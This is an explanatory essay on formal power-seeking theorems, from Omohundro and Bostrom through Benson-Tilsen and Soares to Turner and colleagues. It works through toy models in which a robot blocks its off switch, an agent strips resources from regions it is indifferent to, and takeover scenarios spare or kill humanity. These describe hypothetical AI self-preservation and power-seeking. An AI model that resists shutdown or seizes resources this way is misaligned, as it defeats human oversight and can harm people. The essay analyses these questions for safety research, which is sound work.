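# What power-seeking theorems show about how strongly AI agents would seek power

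## The claim that most goals favour power, and four meanings of its strength

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. AI safety researchers care about the claim because it would let them predict some behaviour of machines whose final goals nobody knows. Whatever its purpose, such a machine would have a reason to keep running and to gather money, computing power and influence. Critics have replied that this worry comes from attributing human instincts to software. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to make the question mathematically precise, and their results are called power-seeking theorems. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend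 To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which shows that in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open.

Knowing that most goals favour power isn't enough to tell whether a machine would fight for its survival or give it up for a small gain. That depends on what is meant by "a strong tendency to seek power", a phrase with at least four meanings.

### From "useful" to "likely to be pursued"

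The informal argument is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that it would resist shutdown and acquire resources simply because it pursues a goal, even if its designers never mentioned survival or money. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

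*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later restates the reasoning in terms of expected utility. The robot's utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which here depends on how many games the robot wins against good players. A rational robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a roboticist unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any future in which that happens has very low utility. Preventing the unplugging therefore raises expected utility. So does getting more computing power, or money for chess books and tutors. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), a post on Omohundro's website, reduces the case for resources to a conditional: if you want to play good chess and more resources would help, "then you should try to get more resources".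 The conditional doesn't take into account how much the resources would help or what you would have to give up to get them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its general form and its name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal across many different final goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

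The word "implying" matters because it connects two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He calls the first Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and the second Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue those things. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

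A defender of Bostrom can reply that these scruples are goals too. Once they count, robbing the bank no longer serves Thorstad's goals overall, so usefulness and pursuit still go together. The reply works, but it makes the first half of Bostrom's sentence harder to establish. Power must now be useful to the agent even after subtracting the damage that pursuing it would do to everything else the agent cares about. Showing that money helps with one goal at a time falls well short of this.

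Bostrom was more careful about strength than the slogan suggests. He disliked the word "drive" because it implies a psychological urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, yet nobody has a drive to do it. (This also weakens the objection about human instincts, since the argument depends only on agents having reasons.) He wrote that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree", but didn't quantify the degree. He thought some means could have no instrumental value at all. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has permanently attached itself to a suitable rock.

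### A robot with an off switch

To turn arguments like these into theorems, the researchers needed a model that defines "goal" and "useful" exactly. Most of them use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and transition probabilities in which an agent collects reward in each state it visits. A small invented example shows the parts.

A robot stands at its desk while a person reaches for the off switch. The robot can allow the shutdown, which puts it in the state "off" for ever, or block the switch, which takes it to a corridor. From the corridor it can go to a workshop or a garden, where it then remains. The five states are desk, off, corridor, workshop and garden. Every action here has a certain outcome, but an MDP can also include chance, such as a block that works nine times in ten. Blocking preserves power in the sense that it leaves the robot a choice between the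 workshop and the garden.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Suppose that for this robot "off" is worth 0.6 per step, the workshop 0.9, the garden 0.2, and the desk and corridor 0. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The robot has four policies, since it faces two choices with two options each. The two policies that allow the shutdown produce the same behaviour, because the robot never reaches the corridor, where it would make the second choice.

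The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away counts for γ × γ × γ times its face value. Later rewards count for almost nothing when γ is near 0 and almost fully when it is near 1. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, averaged over possible outcomes where chance is involved. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

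Shutdown begins one step from now and lasts forever, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.6 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The agent would reach the workshop or the garden one step later, so their rewards are multiplied by γ² + γ³ + … = 8.1. The workshop's return is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the garden's is 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.62. The optimal policy is therefore to block the switch and go to the workshop.

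Now take γ = 0.5. Shutdown brings 0.6 and the workshop only 0.45, so the optimal policy is to let the person press the switch. The goal hasn't changed at all. The robot has merely become less patient, and the step it would waste in the corridor now matters more than the better room behind it. (The answer flips at γ = 2/3.)

A different reward function, with 1 for "off" and 0 for everything else, makes shutdown optimal at any discount rate above zero. So even in this tiny world, most goals may favour survival, but not all do.

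### Share, gain, price and extent

The *share* is the fraction of reward functions for which the power-preserving action is better. Turner and colleagues use "tend to" in this sense in their paper's title, to mean that an action is optimal for most reward functions.

The *gain* is how much more reward the power-preserving action brings under a given reward function. For the patient robot it is 7.29 − 5.4, or 1.89. That number means little on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten would raise it to 18.9 without changing the robot's behaviour. A natural choice is to compare it with the reward at stake, which is the difference between the best and the worst that the robot could do. Here that is 7.29 − 1.62, or 5.67, so the gain is a third of it. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a quantity of the same form as the gain, the value of information, which in formal models is the difference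 between what optimal decisions achieve with the information and without it. That value is never negative in those models, but the gain from blocking can be, as it is for the robot rewarded only for being off.

Share and gain can come apart completely. Imagine 100 goals. Under 99 of them survival is better than shutdown, each time by a thousandth of the reward at stake. Under the last one shutdown is better, by half of the reward at stake. The share is 99 per cent, which sounds overwhelming. Yet the average gain over the 100 goals is about minus 0.004, so on average blocking the switch makes things slightly worse. (An average like this also depends on the decision to measure every goal by its own stake. Other scales would give other averages.)

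If the struggle to block damages a tool and so reduces the reward at stake by, say, one per cent, none of the 100 goals favours blocking any longer.

In another set of 100 goals, only 60 favour survival, but each does so by four tenths of the reward at stake. The one-per-cent penalty would not reverse any of these preferences. Someone who had to keep machines under control might well prefer the set in which 99 per cent favour survival, because there a small bonus for accepting shutdown would remove the problem.

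An agent's *maximum sacrifice* describes its behaviour. It is the most the agent would actually give up to obtain or keep power. For a perfect reward maximiser, this equals the gain. Blocking the switch gains the patient robot 1.89 units of reward, so it would give up at most 1.89 units to block it. If it must give up 1.5 units, it still comes out 0.39 ahead, so it blocks. If it must give up 2 units, it comes out behind, so it gives way.

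How much an agent would give up for power is measured by its own utility function, so it can be a misleading guide to how much harm the agent would do. Omohundro's chess robot will kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. He explains that nothing in the robot's utility function gives murder a negative weight. The robot loses nothing it values by killing, so a gain of one extra game would be reason enough, and the killing need not be a sign of an enormous desire to survive. A maximiser acts on a tiny gain as surely as on a large one, provided that it gives up nothing it values. Knowing that an agent would give up only a little for power is therefore reassuring only if the agent counts the harm as a loss, or if someone can offer it more than it would gain.

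The reward a trained system would give up for power may differ from the reward it would gain from having it. The gain can be calculated from the environment and a reward function, as above. What the system would give up depends on its behaviour, and training does not guarantee behaviour that maximises the reward function the designers wrote down, or any other. A system might never notice that it could block the switch, or might comply out of habit regardless of the stakes, and would then give up less than the gain. It might also have learned to stay on because doing so was rewarded in training, and continue even in situations where staying on loses more reward than it gains. Thorstad remarks that many arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, and that this may not be obvious. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies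 as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave learned policies to future work.

The remaining meaning is *extent*, or how much power an agent seeks before it stops. Thorstad states this as a separate claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Goal Pursuit alone does not imply this. For example, Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people rob banks, and fewer still seek control of the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

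The extent of an agent's power-seeking can be unlimited even when its gain from more power is tiny. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before. But if the agent gives up nothing to get resources and no other action has a higher expected utility, it keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means to check, without limit. Because the gain from the next batch of resources is so small, the agent would give up very little to get it.

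Here cost matters more than appetite. Bostrom expects the cost of resources in space to fall steeply once a civilisation can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves, because a single successful launch could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even for a marginal benefit. Nor does impatience necessarily stop it. Suppose a probe launched in the distant future would cost 1 unit and return 2, and the agent discounts everything at that distance to a hundredth. The launch now looks like a cost of 0.01 for a return of 0.02, and it's still worth making. (Impatience does count against an investment that costs something today and pays much later, and Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped.)

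He also describes agents that would stop gathering resources early. An agent may find no investment in resources worthwhile if it has no easy way to gather them or turn them into something useful, and one that starts late may find that its rivals have taken everything within reach. An agent can also gain a lot from resources but seek them only to a small extent. For example, a robot with a flat battery gains a great deal from one charger but may have no use for a second.

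### From a share of goals to a probability

Even if 99 per cent of goals favour survival, the chance that a given machine favours its own survival depends on how likely it is to have each goal. Turner and colleagues therefore define the probability that an action is optimal relative to a distribution over reward functions, which can represent someone's prior beliefs about what the agent's goal will be. In their example, an agent can go left or right. Going left is certain to be optimal if the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function, and certain not to be if it puts all its weight on another.

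In the earlier example, 99 of the 100 goals favour survival. If every goal is equally likely, the chance that the machine's goal is one of them is 0.99. If the developers instead worked towards the one goal that accepts shutdown, using methods that succeed seven times in ten, the chance is 0.3, even though the share of goals favouring survival is still 99 per cent. Equal likelihood is a substantive assumption about how the machine came to have its goal, even if it can look neutral, and developers who chose the reward themselves would have grounds to reject it. The share could just as well understate the chance, because in an environment where only a tenth of goals favour survival, a training process could make exactly those goals the likely ones.

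Even then, this is the probability that blocking the switch is optimal under the machine's goal. To treat it as the probability that the machine will block the switch, we have to assume that the machine does what is optimal.

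## 2015–2016: a model in which taking resources has a cost

In 2015 the physicist Frank Tipler argued, roughly, that even if resources help with almost any goal, the universe holds plenty of them, so a powerful machine with no interest in people might get its energy elsewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to examine this claim. Soares was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the work in *New paper* (2015), ahead of a conference workshop.

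### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. A resource may be energy, matter or a technology. The resources the agent puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. For example, it can drill only in a region where it has put a drill. An action can change the state of its region, and can use up, return or produce resources. Regions affect one another only through the agent's common pool of resources.

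The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total. Only the final states count, so there is no discount rate and delay does not lower the total. Each action has only one possible outcome. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could end in. Any reason it has to act there is then instrumental.

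Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term *cheap lunch* for a series of actions in one region in which each action returns all the resources it used and at least one also produces something new. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least as much. Their formal definition requires each action to return its resources within a single time step, so a panel qualifies only if one time step is long enough to cover both building it and generating that energy.

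The main theorem is about an agent that is indifferent to some region. Let u be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. Now suppose there is a more ambitious plan for those other regions, which needs extra resources, and that three conditions hold:

1. A cheap lunch in the region supplies the extra resources.
2. The cheap lunch doesn't tie up anything that the ambitious plan needs elsewhere.
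3. The ambitious plan achieves more than u.

Then every optimal strategy takes some new resource from the region.

To prove this, suppose the agent carries out the cheap lunch and uses the resources it gains for the ambitious plan. It then gets more than u in utility from the other regions, plus the constant it assigns to this one. A strategy that takes nothing gets at most u plus the same constant, so it can't be optimal.

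If the agent has no use for more resources, the third condition fails and a weaker theorem applies. If a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region, but another may leave it alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general principle that adding options without giving anything up can't lower the best value an agent can attain, though it may not raise that value either. Acquiring resources in the real world also takes time and may provoke a response, and the calculation has to include both.

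### A valley with five seams of coal

In an invented example, a machine's goal is to light as many lamps as possible in a factory. Each lamp takes one unit of energy to light and adds one unit of utility, and the machine starts with 20 units of energy. Its utility doesn't depend on what happens to a nearby valley, which has five seams of coal. Each seam yields 10 units of energy, but each is deeper than the last and takes more energy to dig.

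| Seam | Energy yielded | Energy spent digging | Net | Lamps lit if digging stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | +2 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 34 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 30 |

The machine digs three seams, which together make up a "cheap lunch", and stops because the fourth would use 11 units to obtain 10. Stripping the whole valley would still produce more lamps than leaving it alone, 30 rather than 20. So showing that a region is profitable as a whole doesn't show that an agent would take everything in it, and an agent may still enter a region whose last seam isn't worth digging.

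If the valley were further away and each seam took 9 more units of energy to dig, digging even the first would use more energy than it yielded, and the machine would leave the valley alone. It would also have no reason to dig if the factory had only 20 lamps.

A richer valley next door would not stop the machine from mining the first. Suppose the second valley offers a net 1,000 units and the factory can use them all. The first valley still adds 15, so the machine mines both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give essentially this answer to Tipler. To show that a machine indifferent to people would leave them alone, he would have to show that stripping the Earth costs more than it yields, however much energy there is in the asteroid belt. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average another 100 million in living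 matter. These figures cover only the yield. On cost, Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that humans already draw a surplus from the biosphere, but they don't estimate what a machine would have to spend.

Their answer also assumes that the machine loses nothing by waiting. If it has only one set of diggers, it can finish the rich valley and then come back for the poor one. A machine that discounted the future or was racing a rival would have to take the delay into account.

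The people in the valley might also protect themselves by offering the machine 16 units of energy to leave the coal alone. It would accept, because digging brings only 15. With better equipment that extracts every seam for 2 units, however, digging would bring 40 and the machine would refuse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point against writers who expected intelligent machines to cooperate because cooperation is useful. In the model, an agent trades only when trade brings more than taking the resources by force.

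### A result about gain, with no count of goals

The theorem is mainly about gain, one of the four meanings of strength. The machine gains 15 lamps from the valley and, as a perfect maximiser, would give up as much as 15 units of energy for access. But the theorem requires only that the ambitious plan beat u by any amount, so it applies equally to a gain of a thousandth of a lamp.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't count how many utility functions satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't show what share of goals it applies to. It doesn't establish the "most" or the "strong" in their conclusion that "most agents will have a strong incentive to pursue these goals".

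The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes some resources. The argument that it would take nearly all of them comes from an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives each region a weight that sets the value of a 1 there.

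Suppose one region has weight zero and the others, all with positive weights, contain at least m zeros between them. Every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If the agent left two, it could always use them to do better elsewhere, either by turning a remaining 0 into a 1 or by sparing a bit it had burned in a region it values. The agent extracts this much because burning a bit takes no resources and the last bit yields as much energy as the first. If extraction took more and more resources, as it does in the coal valley, the agent would stop earlier.

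### What a little concern changes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to agents that care about the region. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the best and worst states the region could end in. If the ambitious plan's utility exceeds u by more than Δu, every optimal strategy still takes some resources.

Suppose the lamp machine values each untouched seam as much as one lamp. It still digs three, because even the third brings a net 2 units. If it values a seam at 3 lamps, it digs two, and if at 6, only one. Above 8 it leaves the valley alone. (The theorem stops applying well before that. Δu is five times the value of a seam and digging gains at most 15, so the guarantee ends when a seam is worth 3 lamps, even though the machine goes on digging.)

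A slight concern therefore has little effect when the gain from ignoring it is large, but it can be decisive when the gain is tiny. Some people think the gain from destroying humanity would be tiny. In a discussion of Soares's later post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that by keeping people alive, AIs would probably give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, mostly because doing so would slightly delay their industrial expansion. On this view, a very small wish to keep humans alive could prevent most deaths from that expansion, though not deaths from other causes.

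Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar number. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 0.45 billionths of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. Both sides think the superintelligence would gain very little by taking Earth's share. They disagree about whether it would care enough to give up even that small gain, and the theorem can't settle this because it takes Δu as an input.

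An agent can also care about a region and still change it. When the agent in the Bit Universe gives a region a positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, burning the other bits or setting them to 1. If the inhabitants prefer a pattern with many zeros, giving the region a higher weight won't preserve that pattern.

### Thorstad's objections and a reply

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of an AI takeover. He finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but hardly new, and gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But the argument is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about humanity. For agents that do care, the extended theorem implies only that they will sometimes move resources when the benefit is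 large enough, which most actors sometimes should do. A forecast of catastrophe would require showing that superintelligent agents are likely to encounter, and prefer, options that drain enough resources to disempower humanity permanently.

He also objects that the model says nothing about how people would design the agent. Designers would presumably choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and they could easily give the human region a large one, so that resources flowed towards people. They could also put an upper bound on the agent's utility or make it averse to risk. Another of his suggestions is to multiply the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. Thorstad thinks it needs an argument to assume that an agent could be clever enough to overpower humanity and yet too simple for any of this. It also needs an argument, he says, to assume that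 the agent would be unmoved by moral reasons. (He makes similar complaints about later theorems.)

Some of these remedies work less well in the model than he suggests. A large weight brings resources into the human region, but the agent uses them to fill it with 1s. Designers would have to specify which states of the region are good, which is harder than choosing a large number. An upper bound on utility doesn't protect the coal valley from an indifferent machine, as long as one more lamp still adds some utility. The bound helps if the machine already values the valley, because it limits the gain that the valley's value has to outweigh. A firm rule against catastrophic acts would protect the valley even from an indifferent machine, but a machine with such a rule would no longer simply maximise the sum of its regional utilities.

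The best reply to Thorstad is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim less than he asks them to show. They write that their model doesn't show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They recommend either avoiding agents that maximise a utility function or giving such agents goals with the right incentives for the regions where humans live. Their theorem undermines one reassurance, that a machine indifferent to us would leave us alone because it could get resources elsewhere. Because that reassurance is about indifferent machines, they can assume indifference when they argue against it. But Thorstad is right that the theorem provides no evidence that machines will be indifferent, and a forecast of takeover needs such evidence.

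The model's world is also very specific. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the model assumes separate regions and particular rules for how resources produce more resources, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a 2018 summary, wanted to know how sensitive the result is to changes in the model, but expected instrumental convergence to appear in many such models.

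Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could find the perfect strategy their agent follows. They add that the model handles survival awkwardly, because the agent is not part of the universe it acts on. One could represent its death by a state after which its actions have no effect, but they consider this somewhat ad hoc.

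## 2019–2021: the theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, set out to count how many goals would give an agent a reason to take resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares hadn't done. He had designed agents that lose reward whenever they change their ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. These agents also avoided damage that people would mind, such as pushing a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, that he'd had no formal explanation for this. So he began working through small Markov decision processes to see which behaviour is optimal in them for many goals at once.

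### The 2019 claim and its correction

Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) was an early version of the paper he published with four co-authors in 2021. He assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and concluded that optimal policies tend to seek power. In the introduction, he made the stronger claim that an action's chance of being optimal is proportional to the power it supplies.

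That claim relied on the last theorem in the paper. Suppose an agent can choose among three final states, and each one's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each state is the best of the three a third of the time, and when it is best its reward averages 3/4. Turner calls the product of these two numbers, 1/4, the state's contribution to power. The theorem, for rewards of this kind, is that if one group of options contributes 2K times as much power as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. (The factor of 2 allows for the fact that an option's average reward, in the cases where it is best, can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1.)

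But the contribution of 1/4 already includes the probability of 1/3, so anyone who wants to use the theorem to find how likely an option is to be optimal has to know the answer first. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, two AI alignment researchers, pointed this out. Before the end of the year, Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, in which he called the relationship "a bit tautological" and softened his language. He knew of no mistake in the proofs, but thought he had misinterpreted them.

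The correction includes a counterexample that Shah suggested. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. After trade school you can still go to college, so trade school leaves three careers open and college only two. Yet if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, you should go to trade school first only when the third career is the best, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it is a detour. No theorem can therefore show that optimal agents always tend to head for the state with the most power. (Turner's first version already contained a diagram that made the same point, although he still wrote the broader claim into the abstract.)

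At the end of 2019, Turner could still argue a narrower claim, that most goals make it optimal to stay alive in Pac-Man or to put off the end of a game of tic-tac-toe, provided the agent gives the far future almost full weight. A year later, in *2019 Review Rewrite*, he announced that he had completely rewritten *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that introduced the work. In 2023 he added a note to the post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims" but practically irrelevant to alignment.

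Turner and colleagues published the replacement in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Shah was now a co-author, along with Logan Smith, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. The new theorems show that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open.

### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner represents an option by its *visit distribution*, a list of how much time an agent will spend in each state if it starts from a given state and follows a given policy. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the times are averages if chance is involved.

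The robot with the off switch has three visit distributions when it starts at its desk. With γ = 0.9 they are:

| What the robot does | Desk | Off | Corridor | Workshop | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks, goes to the workshop | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Blocks, goes to the garden | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. A policy's value is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The table therefore contains everything about the environment that matters to an agent at the desk, whatever its goal.

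Some visit distributions are not strictly the best under any reward function. If the robot could alternate for ever between the workshop and the garden, it would never earn more than it would by staying in whichever of the two had the higher reward. Turner calls such a distribution *dominated*, and it doesn't count as an extra option.

POWER, in capitals, is Turner's measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve goals in general. For a state s it is

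POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the most value the agent can get from s under a reward function R, and the average runs over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can do nothing about where it already is. The factor in front turns a sum over the whole future into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end such as "off", the robot has only one state to stay in. That state's reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2. From the corridor, the robot can choose the better of two states to stay in. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the corridor has POWER 2/3. With three such states to choose from, POWER is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). An action is *POWER-seeking* compared with another if it leads, on average, to states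 with more POWER, so blocking the switch is POWER-seeking compared with allowing shutdown.

Delay reduces POWER. A robot that has to wait one step before choosing among three lasting states has POWER of 1/2 + γ/4. A robot that can choose immediately between two lasting states has POWER of 2/3, so the robot that waits has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

The measure also counts options the agent could never find. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and his co-authors illustrate this with a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. Under uniform rewards, the official POWER is 5/6 regardless of what the agent has learned. But an agent that knows nothing about this world and acts at random has, in effect, POWER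 1/2, one that has learned to reach three of the final states has 3/4, and one that has learned to reach all five has 5/6.

### How one goal becomes another

The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and "off" is worth 0.9, the workshop 0.6 and the garden 0.2. Shutdown is then optimal. Swapping the rewards for "off" and the workshop makes the workshop worth 0.9 and "off" 0.6, so blocking shutdown becomes optimal.

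The same swap works on every reward function that makes shutdown strictly better than blocking. Such a function gives "off" the highest of the three rewards, and the swap moves that reward to the workshop. Two different reward functions can't become the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours blocking, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

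Blocking also has some supporters left over, namely the goals that rate the garden highest. The swap leaves the garden's reward alone, so these goals favour blocking both before and after it. Writing out all six ways to assign the three rewards shows the result:

| Off | Workshop | Garden | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Allow shutdown |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Allow shutdown |
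| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Block |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Block |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Block |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Block |

A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging its rewards. Strictly, the rearrangement includes the desk and the corridor too. If both are worth 0, the full orbit has 60 members, and 40 of them favour blocking.

### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and his co-authors count within orbits, which are finite. They say that blocking is at least as good as shutdown for most reward functions if, within every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour blocking as strictly favour shutdown. In symbols, for any two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function, f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂ means that for every R

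|{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) > f₂(R′)}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) < f₂(R′)}|.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". A tie satisfies it, and so does an orbit whose members are all indifferent. The second part of the theorems rules out a tie in every orbit when the larger set contains an extra option that is best for some goal. The reverse inequality then fails, so at least one orbit has a strict majority for the larger set. The definition doesn't guarantee a strict majority of any particular size, though later work obtained larger majorities, and it doesn't measure how much better the favoured action is.

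The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which can be rearranged in the same way. If a distribution treats all states alike, as in the 2019 version, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging it changes nothing. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for that distribution itself.

Such majorities can't simply be combined. If most reward functions give state B more POWER than state A, and most give state C more than B, most may still not do both, because the two majorities may consist of different reward functions.

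### The results that hold for any discount rate

F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s. One set *contains a copy* of another if some way of swapping states turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger. The numbers in the distributions must match exactly.

Proposition 6.6 compares states. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated part of F(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

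For example, suppose the workshop has a door to the garden. A robot in the workshop can stay there for ever or leave for the garden. Staying there matches staying "off" for ever if "off" and the workshop swap places, so leaving for the garden is an extra option. Most reward functions therefore give the workshop at least as much POWER as "off".

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. Let F(a) be the visit distributions of the policies that begin with a, and suppose F(a) contains a copy of F(a′). Two conclusions then follow for every γ, each with a side condition:

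1. If the agent can't get back to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′ for most reward functions.
2. If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s, then P(a is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(a′ is optimal).

On the podcast AXRP, Turner explained this using the example of a trip to the grocery store. You can ring a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. If you insult your friend, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get a lift. Asking politely keeps more options open, so it tends to be optimal however patient you are.

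He also called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". The robot at its desk doesn't meet it, because blocking shutdown adds a step through the corridor. Allowing shutdown gives visits of 1 and 9, while blocking it gives 1, 0.9 and 8.1, and swapping states can't turn one list into the other.

The failure can matter for an impatient agent: with γ = 0.5, a general claim that most reward functions favour survival in this world would be false. In the orbit of a reward function with the values 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, 70 of the 120 members favour shutdown and only 50 favour blocking. Four of the five values are at least 0.9, so "off" probably has a high reward, whereas blocking requires high rewards in both the corridor and one of the rooms. If all five rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a short calculation shows that blocking is optimal at least half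 the time, with probability 1/2 + γ/6.

### Shutdown and the long run

The corridor stops mattering if the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future (the case γ = 1), because only the long run then counts. A *recurrent state distribution* gives the proportion of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. The robot has three, since it can end up always off, always in the workshop or always in the garden. A policy is average-optimal if it earns the highest average reward.

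Theorem 6.13 says where such agents end up. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from s. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and every other undominated distribution the agent could reach involves entirely different states. Then

P(an average-optimal policy ends up in D) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(an average-optimal policy ends up in D′).

Here D consists of the workshop and the garden, and D′ consists of "off". Swapping "off" with the workshop gives the copy of D′ in D, and the extra option, the garden, gives blocking its majority in some orbits.

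Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in another state, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up outside the given state as in it. If there is a third such state, the two outcomes can't always be equally likely. The agent may still pass through the given state, as a robot may walk across the middle of a room without staying there.

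Shutdown is different if the robot can never leave the "off" state, because a robot that enters it also ends up there. A robot that ends up elsewhere must therefore never enter it. Turner and his co-authors use this to get from a statement about final destinations to their conclusion that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

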